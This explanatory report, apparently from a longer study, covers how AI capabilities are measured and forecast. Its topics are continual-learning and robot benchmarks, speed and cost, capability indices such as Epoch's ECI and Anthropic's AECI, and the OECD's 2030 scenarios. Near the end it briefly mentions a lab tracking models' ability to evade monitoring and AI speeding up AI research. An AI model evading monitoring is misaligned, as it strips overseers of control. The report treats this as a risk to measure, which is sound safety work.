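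Anthropic's 26% describes observed practice, but outsiders have trouble checking it. METR had a high level of access to the company when it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor its measures, which would give them a chance to check Claude's ratings of Claude.

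## Deciding whether learning, physical skill, speed and cost need their own axes

An AI system could score well on performance, breadth and autonomy but still forget everything it learned last week, be unable to carry a box, or cost more than the person whose work it does. Learning, physical skill, speed and cost should each have a separate axis only if systems can differ on it while matching on the other axes, researchers can measure it, and the result would change somebody's plans.

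### Four ways to carry knowledge forward

Suppose an office assistant finds out on Monday that one client wants all letters in Welsh. It could apply this on Friday in four ways:

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Long input | The system rereads Monday's conversation before each task | The history eventually becomes too long or too expensive to reread |
| Notes and stored memory | The system writes the rule in a file and looks it up later | It may record the wrong thing or fail to look |
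| Retraining by the developer | A later version of the model includes the lesson | The lesson has to reach the developer, and the office has to wait |
| Lasting change from experience | The model's weights, the numbers that training sets, change while it is in use | New learning can overwrite old knowledge |

Researchers disagree about which of these count as continual learning. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) includes both notes and changes to the weights, and writes each step of learning as

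(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

where θ is the model's weights, s is what the system has stored outside them, e is its new experience, and U is the procedure that produces the updated weights θ′ and store s′. In the systems it tested, only s changed. Hobbs and colleagues set a stricter standard. In their Progress Continues scenario, the systems of 2030 still lack fully flexible and automatic continual learning, but approximate it with very long inputs, databases of key facts and frequent retraining. The *Exam*'s definition would already count a system that keeps such a database as a continual learner, so a scenario that uses the term needs to define it.

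Changing the weights is the hardest method to get right. Researchers showed in 1989 that training a neural network on new material could wipe out what it had learned before. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) describes a recent experiment in which a language model adjusted its own weights to repair a deliberately damaged version of itself. Downes thinks this could be a turning point, but repairing known damage falls far short of learning a firm's habits over several months.

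### Testing learning after deployment

GPT-6.2's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that it can master an unfamiliar game quickly, but not that it would remember how to play a month later. A high score after a month of use doesn't show that a system learned during that month, since it might have scored as well on its first day.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, dealt with this by running each system twice on the same series of problems, once with its earlier experience and once starting afresh every time. They then calculated the improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

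gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

In one of the test's six areas, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The database has cryptic labels and stores prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The system may make up to 15 exploratory searches per question, and its score is the share of those searches it doesn't use. Suppose a system needs 12 searches per question without experience and nine with it. Its score rises from 0.2 to 0.4. If the maximum score is 1, it has gained 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, or 25%.

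The best system's average across the six areas was almost the same, at 25.4%. That system was Claude Sonnet 4.6 using the simplest method, rereading its whole history. Specialised memory software did no better. With GPT-5.4, rereading produced a gain of 20.1% at $18 per run, while a memory system called ACE produced 8.6% at $63. Another, Mem0, roughly matched rereading. Systems often stuck to mistaken early conclusions even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

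*SCLATE* (2026) reports a better result for memory software. Over 30 simulated workdays, every memory set-up beat having no memory, although none was best for all models. This is compatible with the finding of Asawa and colleagues, who compared memory software with rereading everything, a much harder baseline to beat than having no memory. They also used series of only tens of problems, whereas an assistant that has worked somewhere for a year may have far too much history to reread.

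*Continual Learning Exam* is closer to a real job. Each of its 120 tasks is a series of five assignments in the same role, and a system must pass one to reach the next. A chip engineer's series, for example, begins with a comparison of two versions of a processor design and ends with fault notices for customers. Claude Opus 5 did best, completing 47.67% of the 600 assignments when it could revise each one once after feedback. But this score combines learning with skill the system already had. A system with a fixed 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would complete about 46% of the 600 without improving. The researchers acknowledge that, to isolate learning, they would have to repeat the test and wipe the system's memory before each task.

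A good test should also check whether learning on the job makes a model worse at other tasks. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) does this with seven standard tests of general ability, in areas such as science, mathematics and programming.

### Whether regular updates do the same job

The main objection to a learning axis, raised at the OECD meeting, is that regular model updates could achieve much the same result as learning. This is largely right for public knowledge. When a country changes its tax rates, a developer can train the new rates into its model once for every customer, which may well be better than having thousands of assistants each learn them separately.

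The argument fails for knowledge that is private to one workplace. A developer couldn't teach a model the cryptic labels in one company's database unless the company shared them. Even then, the developer wouldn't want to train them into a model for everyone, because the same label might mean something else at another company.

Updates can also arrive too late. Suppose a developer releases a new version every three months, and each version's training data ends two months before release. A lesson learned at a random time then takes at least two months to reach users, and three and a half months on average. If a hospital adopts emergency procedures for a six-week outbreak, the outbreak will be over before any update can include them.

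Neither problem requires a model that rewrites its own weights. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that agents with fixed weights could learn from the feedback they received while working. The stored experience also helped other models, so an organisation can switch to a newer model without losing what the old one learned. Updates for public knowledge and notes for private knowledge could provide much of what people want from continual learning, if the notes work well. A gain of 25% suggests that the notes still needed a lot of improvement in mid-2026.

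Learning also seems to vary separately from performance. When Asawa and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the same kind of notepad, the two models' scores were too close to separate reliably, but Sonnet's gain was 18.2% and GPT-5.4's was 7.8%. A learning axis is therefore worth having where local knowledge matters, as in casework, nursing or the maintenance of old software. It should measure how much a system improves with experience, whatever the method. A planner interested only in self-contained problems, such as mathematical proofs, can leave it out.

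### Physical skill

Physical skill is the ability to perceive the physical world and act on it through a body, such as a robot arm. Many definitions of advanced AI leave it out. Morris and colleagues treat it as optional, and the Government Office for Science defines all three of its capability trajectories for 2030 by cognitive tasks.

Leaving out physical skill makes sense for anyone planning for office work, which a system can do without hands. It also simplifies measurement, because a robot's success depends on its hardware and on the software that connects the model to the motors. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a separately trained controller. A low score may therefore result from a poor controller or gripper.

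Leaving robots out of a description of general-purpose AI used to be reasonable because such systems could barely control them. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't work out how to connect to a robot dog. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 later did every task that teams of Anthropic employees had completed with the dog, about 20 times as fast as the fastest team. The employees weren't robotics experts, though, and Ilie and colleagues say that language models are far from solving robotics.

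Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) describes a broader test. Language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and two three-fingered hands in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice attempts at each task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts at the task, each in a new room with different lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

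The results varied widely between tasks. Astra got perfect scores for playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart. Every model could walk to a goal without knocking into packages. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and none of them finished with any laundry in the washing machine. The 61% figure therefore doesn't mean that a robot could do most of the housework in a care home.

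Models have also quickly become better at operating real robots. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers a test by the robotics company XDOF in which models operate a two-armed robot. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts at 16 tasks, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 previous attempts.

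Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many robot tests in one index. Language models now hold the top two places, ahead of models built specifically for robots. On one test with real robots, however, the best language model fully completes only one in ten of the hardest tasks. Playground, which evaluates robot models, calculates that this would rise to nine in ten within a year at the pace since September, but only to about one in four at the pace of the past two years. The faster projection is based on only three months of progress, so a scenario writer should consider both projections.

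The index also gives some evidence that physical skill is a separate dimension. Models that are better at programming are usually better at controlling robots, with a rank correlation of 0.81 across 21 models, but a larger gain in one doesn't always come with a larger gain in the other. Between Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, the average percentile on programming tests rose from 64 to 84, and the robot rating rose by 70 points. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the programming percentile rose only from 79 to 86, but the robot rating rose by 317 points. On Playground's scale, a 70-point gain multiplies a model's odds of beating a given rival by 1.5, and a 317-point gain multiplies them by six.

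Experts can misjudge physical progress too. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's designer admits that he greatly underestimated the robots. He had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of touch, but the company Physical Intelligence trained robots on demonstrations to do both using cameras alone.

### Forgetful AI and Digital-Only AI

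Hobbs and colleagues show what separate axes for learning and physical skill can add to a scenario. In Progress Continues, AI can do many professional computer tasks that would take a person about a month. Two variants of the scenario each hold back one group of abilities. The table uses the OECD's nine indicators, on which 5 is roughly human level.

| Indicator | Progress Continues | Forgetful AI | Digital-Only AI |
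|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Social interaction | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Problem solving | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Creativity | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Vision | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Manipulation | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Robotic intelligence | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The scores add up to 33 for the main scenario and 30 for each variant, so the totals can't distinguish Forgetful AI from Digital-Only AI. But a social services department would need very different plans for the two. It could use Forgetful AI for a self-contained report but not for following a family's case over a year, because the system tends to fail when it has to retain information that wasn't in its training data. Digital-Only AI could manage the case files for years, but people would still have to do all the lifting, washing and cooking.

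The variants also show that a writer can't lower one score without changing others. In Forgetful AI, weak memory lowers the scores for social interaction and problem solving by one level each, since it is hard to deal with people without remembering them. Hobbs and colleagues say that weak memory also hampers advanced language skills, but the language score stays at 4, so scoring in whole levels evidently hides some of the effect.

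The robot results of autumn 2026 make the Digital-Only AI scenario look less likely than when Hobbs and colleagues wrote, but the dishes and laundry are good reasons to keep it.

### Speed and cost

Speed is how long a system takes to complete a task, and cost is what the user pays for it, including failed attempts. Suppose a benefits agency receives 40,000 claims a day, of which 2% are fraudulent, and has $5,000 a day to spend on checking them. It can choose between two systems with the same score:

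| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraudulent claims it detects | 90% | 90% |
| Cost per claim | $2 | $0.10 |
| Time per claim | 20 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Claims the agency can afford to check each day | 2,500 | All 40,000 |
| Fraudulent claims it catches each day | 45 | 720 |

System B catches 16 times as many fraudulent claims, and the agency has $1,000 left over. B is also quick enough to use while the claimant waits at the counter. The agency could run 35 copies of A around the clock to process its 2,500 claims, but each claim would still take 20 minutes.

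Real systems with equal scores can differ in the same way. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra both completed 199 assignments (33.17%) in *Continual Learning Exam*. Sol cost $210.83 and took 28.2 hours, while Terra cost $83.16 and took 20.2 hours. That is $1.06 per completed assignment for Sol and 42 cents for Terra. Sol finished more of the full five-step ladders, 21 compared with 15, so the relative cost gap is smaller for a buyer who needs whole projects, at about $10 per completed ladder for Sol and $5.50 for Terra.

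A cheap system can be slow. The model Hy3 completed 27.33% of the assignments for $16.18 but took 80.3 hours. Unless a scenario specifies whether "efficient" refers to time or money, the word could describe a cheap, slow system like Hy3 or a fast, expensive one.

The main argument against a cost axis is that prices depend on more than the system. A developer can halve its price to win customers without changing the model. The Government Office for Science therefore puts the expense of AI under distribution and access. Price belongs there, but the computing a system needs for each task is a property of the system, and it limits how far the developer can cut the price without losing money.

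Speed is less useful for telling scenarios apart if AI is much faster than people in all of them. This is plausible for digital work, and Hobbs and colleagues assume it in Progress Continues. It isn't yet true of robots. On the hardest real-robot tasks in Playground's analysis, the best language model needs about 30 minutes and $115 of computing for each task it completes. A person who took equally long would cost as much at $230 an hour.

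For most scenarios, it is simplest to attach a time and a cost to every performance level instead of adding two more axes. Lifland and Jurkovic did this for their superhuman coder. Separate axes make sense when the volume of work or the wait for an answer determines the policy, as it would for the benefits agency.

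## Combining dimensions into a profile or a single index

A capability profile scores each dimension separately, so it can distinguish scenarios such as Forgetful AI and Digital-Only AI, which have the same total. A capability index, a single number computed from many benchmark results, loses such differences. But it would be hard to tell from profiles whether AI is improving faster than it did in 2023, because the profiles of 200 models would contain 1,800 scores on the OECD's nine indicators alone.

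The simplest index is an average, but an average is only fair if every model has taken the same tests, and few have. Developers stop using a test once it is saturated, and people rarely run new tests on old models. To deal with this, AI researchers have borrowed item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who sit different papers.

### How an index joins different tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a simple version of this theory. Each model m has a capability, C_m. Each benchmark b has a difficulty, D_b, and a slope, α_b. The predicted score is

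score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ is the logistic function that METR also uses for time horizons. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score changes on either side of that point.

Suppose there are two benchmarks, Easy and Hard, each with a slope of 0.1, and two models:

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 27% |
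| Model B | Not tested | 50% |

The natural logarithm of 0.73/0.27 is about 1. Dividing by the slope gives 10, so Model A's capability is 10 points above Easy's difficulty. The same calculation puts it 10 points below Hard's difficulty, so Hard is 20 points harder than Easy. Model B scored 50% on Hard, so its capability equals Hard's difficulty and is 10 points above Model A's. The formula predicts that Model B would score 88% on Easy. A plain average of the available scores would have rated the two models equal, at 50% each.

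The comparison depends on Model A having taken both tests. If it had taken only Easy, nobody could tell how much of the gap between 73% and 50% came from the tests and how much from the models. In practice, the slopes are also unknown at the start, so the method needs many models that have taken some of the same tests.

Slopes matter because the same improvement can look large on one test and small on another. Epoch AI gives the example of ARC-AGI and WeirdML (a test of unusual machine-learning problems), which both have a difficulty of 145.4 on its scale.

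| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

A headline about a 47-point leap on ARC-AGI and one about a 20-point gain on WeirdML could therefore describe the same amount of progress.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own runs, which used a consistent set-up, and others came from outside sources, where the scaffold often varied from model to model. The team dropped any model with three or fewer scores. Three of them worked at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which funded the work.

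A computer then searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best predicted the real scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. This takes a few seconds. The search uses no information about when a model came out or how much computing power its developer used, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

The scale is arbitrary. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does adding 50 to every capability and difficulty. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the original GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

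Epoch AI uses the same approach for its public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it keeps up to date. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As with temperatures in Celsius, differences are meaningful but ratios are not, so the scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but it may not be equally useful. An accountant, for example, would benefit much less from a gain that takes a system from hopeless to poor at bookkeeping than from one that takes it from nearly good enough to good enough.

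Epoch AI lists 41 benchmarks in one version of the index. It now fits them with a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each AI model's capability. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* says the change gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. In one set of results, OpenAI's o3 had an ECI of 147.1, with a 90% interval of 145.3 to 148.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 144.6, with an interval of 142.6 to 147.3. o3 was probably ahead, but the intervals overlap and the size of the gap is uncertain.

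An index stays useful longer than any one benchmark, but it still needs a supply of hard tests. Epoch AI includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because a score near either end gives little information about how far the model's ability is above or below the test's difficulty. When almost every model fails a new test, the method tends to overestimate the test's difficulty, and the estimate can change once better models arrive. Since Epoch AI re-estimates all models and tests together, an old model's ECI can change even if nobody has tested it again.

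The weights are also set statistically, so a benchmark has more influence if it separates models well, whether or not its tasks are useful to an employer. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, much as dividing bookkeeping into ten entries inflates a breadth score. A specialised model can have a low ECI even if it is excellent in its own field. Developers may also report only their better results or train for particular tests. Epoch AI's own runs reduce the first problem but help much less with the second.

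### The pace of progress on the index

Between them, the frontier models in the study gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. To express this in more familiar terms, Ho and colleagues matched their scores to METR's time horizons and found that

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C_m − 4.58)

The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. By this formula, a gain of 0.55 units a year doubles the time horizon about every four months, although the paper's main text gives five. Epoch AI's later figures agree with the shorter time. It found that the frontier had gained 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. When the index launched, about five points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time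 horizon, which implies one doubling every 4.3 months.

Progress probably sped up in 2024. Ho and colleagues found a break in April of that year, when the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Epoch AI later estimated that progress accelerated by 90% that same month, and that growth in METR's time horizons accelerated by 40% in October 2024. Both accelerations came around the time developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

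The evidence for an acceleration is stronger than the evidence for its exact date. In simulations, the method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. METR's figures do not fully confirm the index, because both rely heavily on technical tasks with checkable answers. Such tasks particularly suit reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results.

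Ho and colleagues also extended the trend to October 2028. They projected a capability score of about 4.4, which they translated into a time horizon of 17 weeks (range 2.6 to 30). A planner should convert this into hours before using it. Their formula gives about 1,900 hours for a score of 4.4, which is 11 weeks of continuous time or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. The 17 weeks are closer to the first figure, so they appear to be weeks of continuous time, which is far more work than a person does in four months.

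The index can also help distinguish gains due to better methods from gains due to more computing power. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to train a model to a given score fell about sixfold a year. But the estimate depends on how much extra computing power raises capability, which they worked out from only three families of Llama models. Across the three, the plausible yearly reduction ranged from none to 50-fold.

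### The indices at METR and Anthropic

In its November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, METR added its own index, the MCI, to its time horizons. Like Fithian's ability scores, an index doesn't require data on how long tasks take humans, because researchers can estimate a task's difficulty from how AI systems perform on it. But an employer can picture a two-hour task more easily than a number on an abstract scale.

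The judgement tasks in the same update are harder to put on any scale. Newsroom America reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing AI evaluations, where models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This is progress, even though METR's staff found none of the designs useful. But a task that nearly all models fail hardly helps to place them on an index. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

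Anthropic has adapted Epoch AI's method for internal use and calls the result the AECI. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes on the research group, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models have scores on both Anthropic's benchmarks and the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores aren't directly comparable, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on both indices.

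The AECI was part of the public evidence in METR's assessment of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports METR's estimate of the acceleration. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the gain, but it had no decisive evidence. Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders have to rely on the public chart more than they should.

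That chart also allows more than one interpretation. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew it with different sets of models and trend lines. One version combined a single jump, when Anthropic developed its larger Mythos models, with a 63% rise in the underlying pace. METR had argued against a jump alone, but this combination fitted the data quite well. The two explanations would lead to different forecasts for 2028, even though their lines look much the same up to now. A jump from a larger model need not happen again soon, whereas AI that speeds up its own development could keep doing so.

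In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) compared the index with pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the pretraining losses of his company's models since GPT-3.5. He proposed that AI companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

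Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, published its losses in reply. Loss is an excellent research tool, he wrote, and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't capture the second stage, reinforcement learning. The figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of the post, show how much this can matter:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
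|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, yet it scored 12 points below o3 on the index. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan also objects that a company could change its loss by altering the training mix or the format of the test. He adds that a limit on loss might push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Companies also measure loss with their own code, so outsiders can compare only the slopes.

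Because the index covers both stages of training, it is the better summary of what a finished model can do. Anthropic doesn't propose to rely on it alone, though, and plans to track a small profile chosen for one particular risk: general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. It also plans to share data with OpenAI and others.

Kaplan's post also gives a rough idea of how far a company's internal models may be ahead of its public ones. The forum user Seth Lifland (2026) notes in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that an internal Anthropic model has an AECI of 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model. At the recent trend dprkay used, 29 points a year, the gap is about 12 weeks of progress. Forecasters should specify whether "the frontier" in a scenario includes such internal models.

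### Whether one ability explains the scores

An index makes most sense if models that do well on one test also tend to do well on others. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI tested for this with principal components analysis, which finds the combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the combination that accounts for most of the remaining variation. Ho and colleagues report that two components explained most of the variation in Burnham's analysis. The larger was close to Ho and colleagues' capability score. Burnham called the other "Claudiness" because it combined strong programming with weak vision and mathematics, a pattern common in Claude models.

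In Ho and colleagues' results, a single number accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures slightly overstate how much one number can explain, because Ho and colleagues had already used the same 1,324 scores to estimate 255 capabilities, difficulties and slopes.

Some of the remaining 19% to 29% is noise or differences in set-up, but some reflects real specialisation. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which includes images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The index leaves out these differences, which a buyer choosing a model for a programming team would want to know.

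The number of factors also depends on which tests the researchers include. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* analysed 100 models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six that measured reasoning and ten from a safety suite. It found two main dimensions, reasoning and safety, without using information about which test was which. With only the six reasoning tests, it could hardly have found a safety dimension. Similarly, an index without any robot tests can't reveal a separate physical ability.

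Ai2 also found that benchmarks don't always measure what their names suggest. BBQ, a test of social bias, mainly tracked reasoning. On WMDP, which tests dangerous knowledge, models that reasoned better tended to score lower, because a model's score rises when it refuses or fails to give the answer. If WMDP scores were averaged into a capability index without being reversed, they would lower the index for models that know more.

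Even a very strong common factor wouldn't prove that models have one underlying ability. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies are correlated across a primary school because both increase with age. Similarly, different AI abilities could be correlated because many of them improve over time, as developers add data, computing power and better training methods.

This effect could be strong. Suppose programming and image recognition are unrelated abilities, but developers improve both by 10 points a year. Each model's two scores also vary randomly and independently around the trend, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Across models released evenly over four years, the two sets of scores would have a correlation of 0.84, and a single component would account for 92% of the variation. Among models released in the same month, the correlation would be zero.

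Developers' priorities could also produce a common factor. If every company trains its models hard on programming and mathematics, scores in both will rise together whether or not one skill helps with the other. The Sonnet models' index rose 10 points while their pretraining loss barely changed, which is consistent with this explanation but also with reinforcement learning having improved some general skill, such as checking one's own work. As the Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* argues, average accuracy is weak evidence of why a model succeeds.

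Researchers could help separate the explanations by looking for the common factor among models of the same age and size, or by training a model on one skill and testing whether unrelated ones improve. The index's close match with METR's time horizons doesn't show which explanation is right, because both rise with the release date. The scores show that abilities have tended to improve together, but this might not continue if companies start to specialise, or if a government restricts training in one area, such as cyberattacks.

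The common factor among AI models is also of little use for comparing them with people. When ARC-AGI-3 was new, the leading models were far worse than people at its games but far better than most people at mathematics. A single ranking of tasks by difficulty can't fit both groups well, so no ECI score corresponds to "human-level".

### When to use an index or a profile

An index is better than a profile for tracking the pace of progress. It can compare models from 2023 and 2026 that have no unsaturated test in common, and it can show within months that progress may have sped up. For this purpose, it doesn't matter much whether there is one underlying ability, as long as the mix of tests stays reasonably stable. A government could treat a sustained change in the trend as a reason to review its plans, but the 38% false alarm rate is too high for such a change to trigger a new policy by itself.

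Judging which jobs or risks are affected requires a profile, with a separate score for each capability. A 10-point rise in a single index could come mostly from programming, which would affect a software company long before a care home. A security agency cares how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, even if the model is mediocre at everything else.

Epoch AI offers a compromise, with separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. These indices help in choosing between models, but Epoch AI scales them all to match the general one, so a model could score 155 both in a field where AI is far better than people and in one where it is still useless. A labour ministry that wants to know which occupations to worry about needs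 scores that compare AI with the people who do the work.

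## Setting capability levels for a future year and checking them later

A scenario for 2030 needs capability levels exact enough that someone in 2030 can tell whether AI has reached them. In February 2026, Hobbs and colleagues set levels for the OECD in three forms: written descriptions, scores on the OECD's nine indicators, and the length of tasks AI can complete. As of December 2026, some of these levels can already be checked.

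### The OECD's four scenarios

| Scenario | AI in mid-2030 | What people still do | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Closely resembles the best systems of 2025 | Write detailed instructions, supply context and review the work | Airliner speeds, which levelled off at about 500 knots |
| Progress Slows | Does well-defined tasks that take people hours or days | Define the tasks and review important decisions | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
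| Progress Continues | Does many professional computer tasks that take people about a month | Set broad goals and limits | The steady doubling of chips' computing power |
| Progress Accelerates | Matches or beats people at most or all cognitive tasks | Collaborate where necessary | The cost of DNA sequencing, which fell at an increasing rate |

The experts consulted for the paper mostly expected something like Progress Slows or Progress Continues, but all of them thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible. Hobbs and colleagues also note that one scenario can follow another. For example, AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau.

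The indicator scores run from 1 to 5, with 5 roughly at human level:

| Indicator | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
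| Manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Progress Stalls and Progress Slows have the same score on five of the nine indicators. Hobbs and colleagues expect some improvement on those five in Progress Slows, but less than a whole level. Someone who rated AI's vision at 3 in 2030 couldn't tell from that score which of the two scenarios had happened.

No score falls from one scenario to the next, so the main scenarios still run in a straight line from less to more capable AI, which members of the OECD's expert group had complained about. Hobbs and colleagues address this by adding two variants to each scenario, including Forgetful AI and Digital-Only AI. In Simple AI Agents, a variant of Progress Stalls, metacognition rises to 3 while the other scores stay the same, and AI can run simple errands on a computer with acceptable reliability. Simple Robots, a variant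 of Progress Slows, raises both physical scores to 3. The two variants of Progress Accelerates are AGI, which scores 5 on every indicator, and superintelligence, which exceeds the scale on seven of them.

### Extrapolating task length to 2030

Hobbs and colleagues made the scenarios more concrete by extending trends in the time horizon, the length of task that AI completes 50% of the time. For software, they started from GPT-5's 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months. Each scenario has its own rule for what happens next. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, which is 58 months before June 2030, so a reader can recompute the results:

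| Scenario | Rule | Doublings by June 2030 | Recomputed horizon | OECD's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Plateau at double the starting length | 1 | 4.6 hours | 4 hours |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 4.8 | About 60 hours | 2 days |
| Continues | Every doubling takes seven months | 8.3 | About 43,000 minutes (710 hours) | 24 days |
| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 16.7 | About 15 million minutes (250,000 hours) | More than 1 month |

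In Progress Slows, the first five doublings take 7, 9.1, 11.8, 15.4 and 20 months. The first four take 43 months in total and bring the horizon to about 37 hours. The fifth would bring it to 73 hours after 63 months, so the horizon in June 2030 is between 37 and 73 hours.

The recomputed figure for Progress Accelerates is about 125 years of full-time work. The curve rises so steeply because its doubling times, 7, 6.3, 5.67 months and so on, add up to a finite total:

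7 + 7 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.9² + … = 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months

Infinitely many doublings would therefore fit into 70 months, and the horizon would become infinite in June 2031. The formula gives no finite value after that date. This means that the rule can describe only a few years of acceleration, not that AI would become infinitely capable. A planner who wants a scenario for 2035 will need a different rule.

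The result is also very sensitive to the 10% figure, which Hobbs and colleagues call relatively arbitrary. They estimate that Progress Accelerates would arrive in 2027 if each doubling were 30% faster than the last, in 2034 if each were 3% faster, and in 2037 with no acceleration. Other forecasts that use a similar assumption are also sensitive to it. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that this assumption alone can move the AI Futures Project's date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

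Hobbs and colleagues report anything above 43,830 minutes as "more than 1 month", because they think the time horizon stops being a useful measure at about that length. This avoids the steepest part of the curve. Cotra gives a good reason to agree. One person has to debug a program from start to finish, but a team can divide up a year-long software project, so a system that reliably handled 80-hour tasks might be able to complete projects of almost any size. She doubts that dividing up the work would fully solve the problem, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

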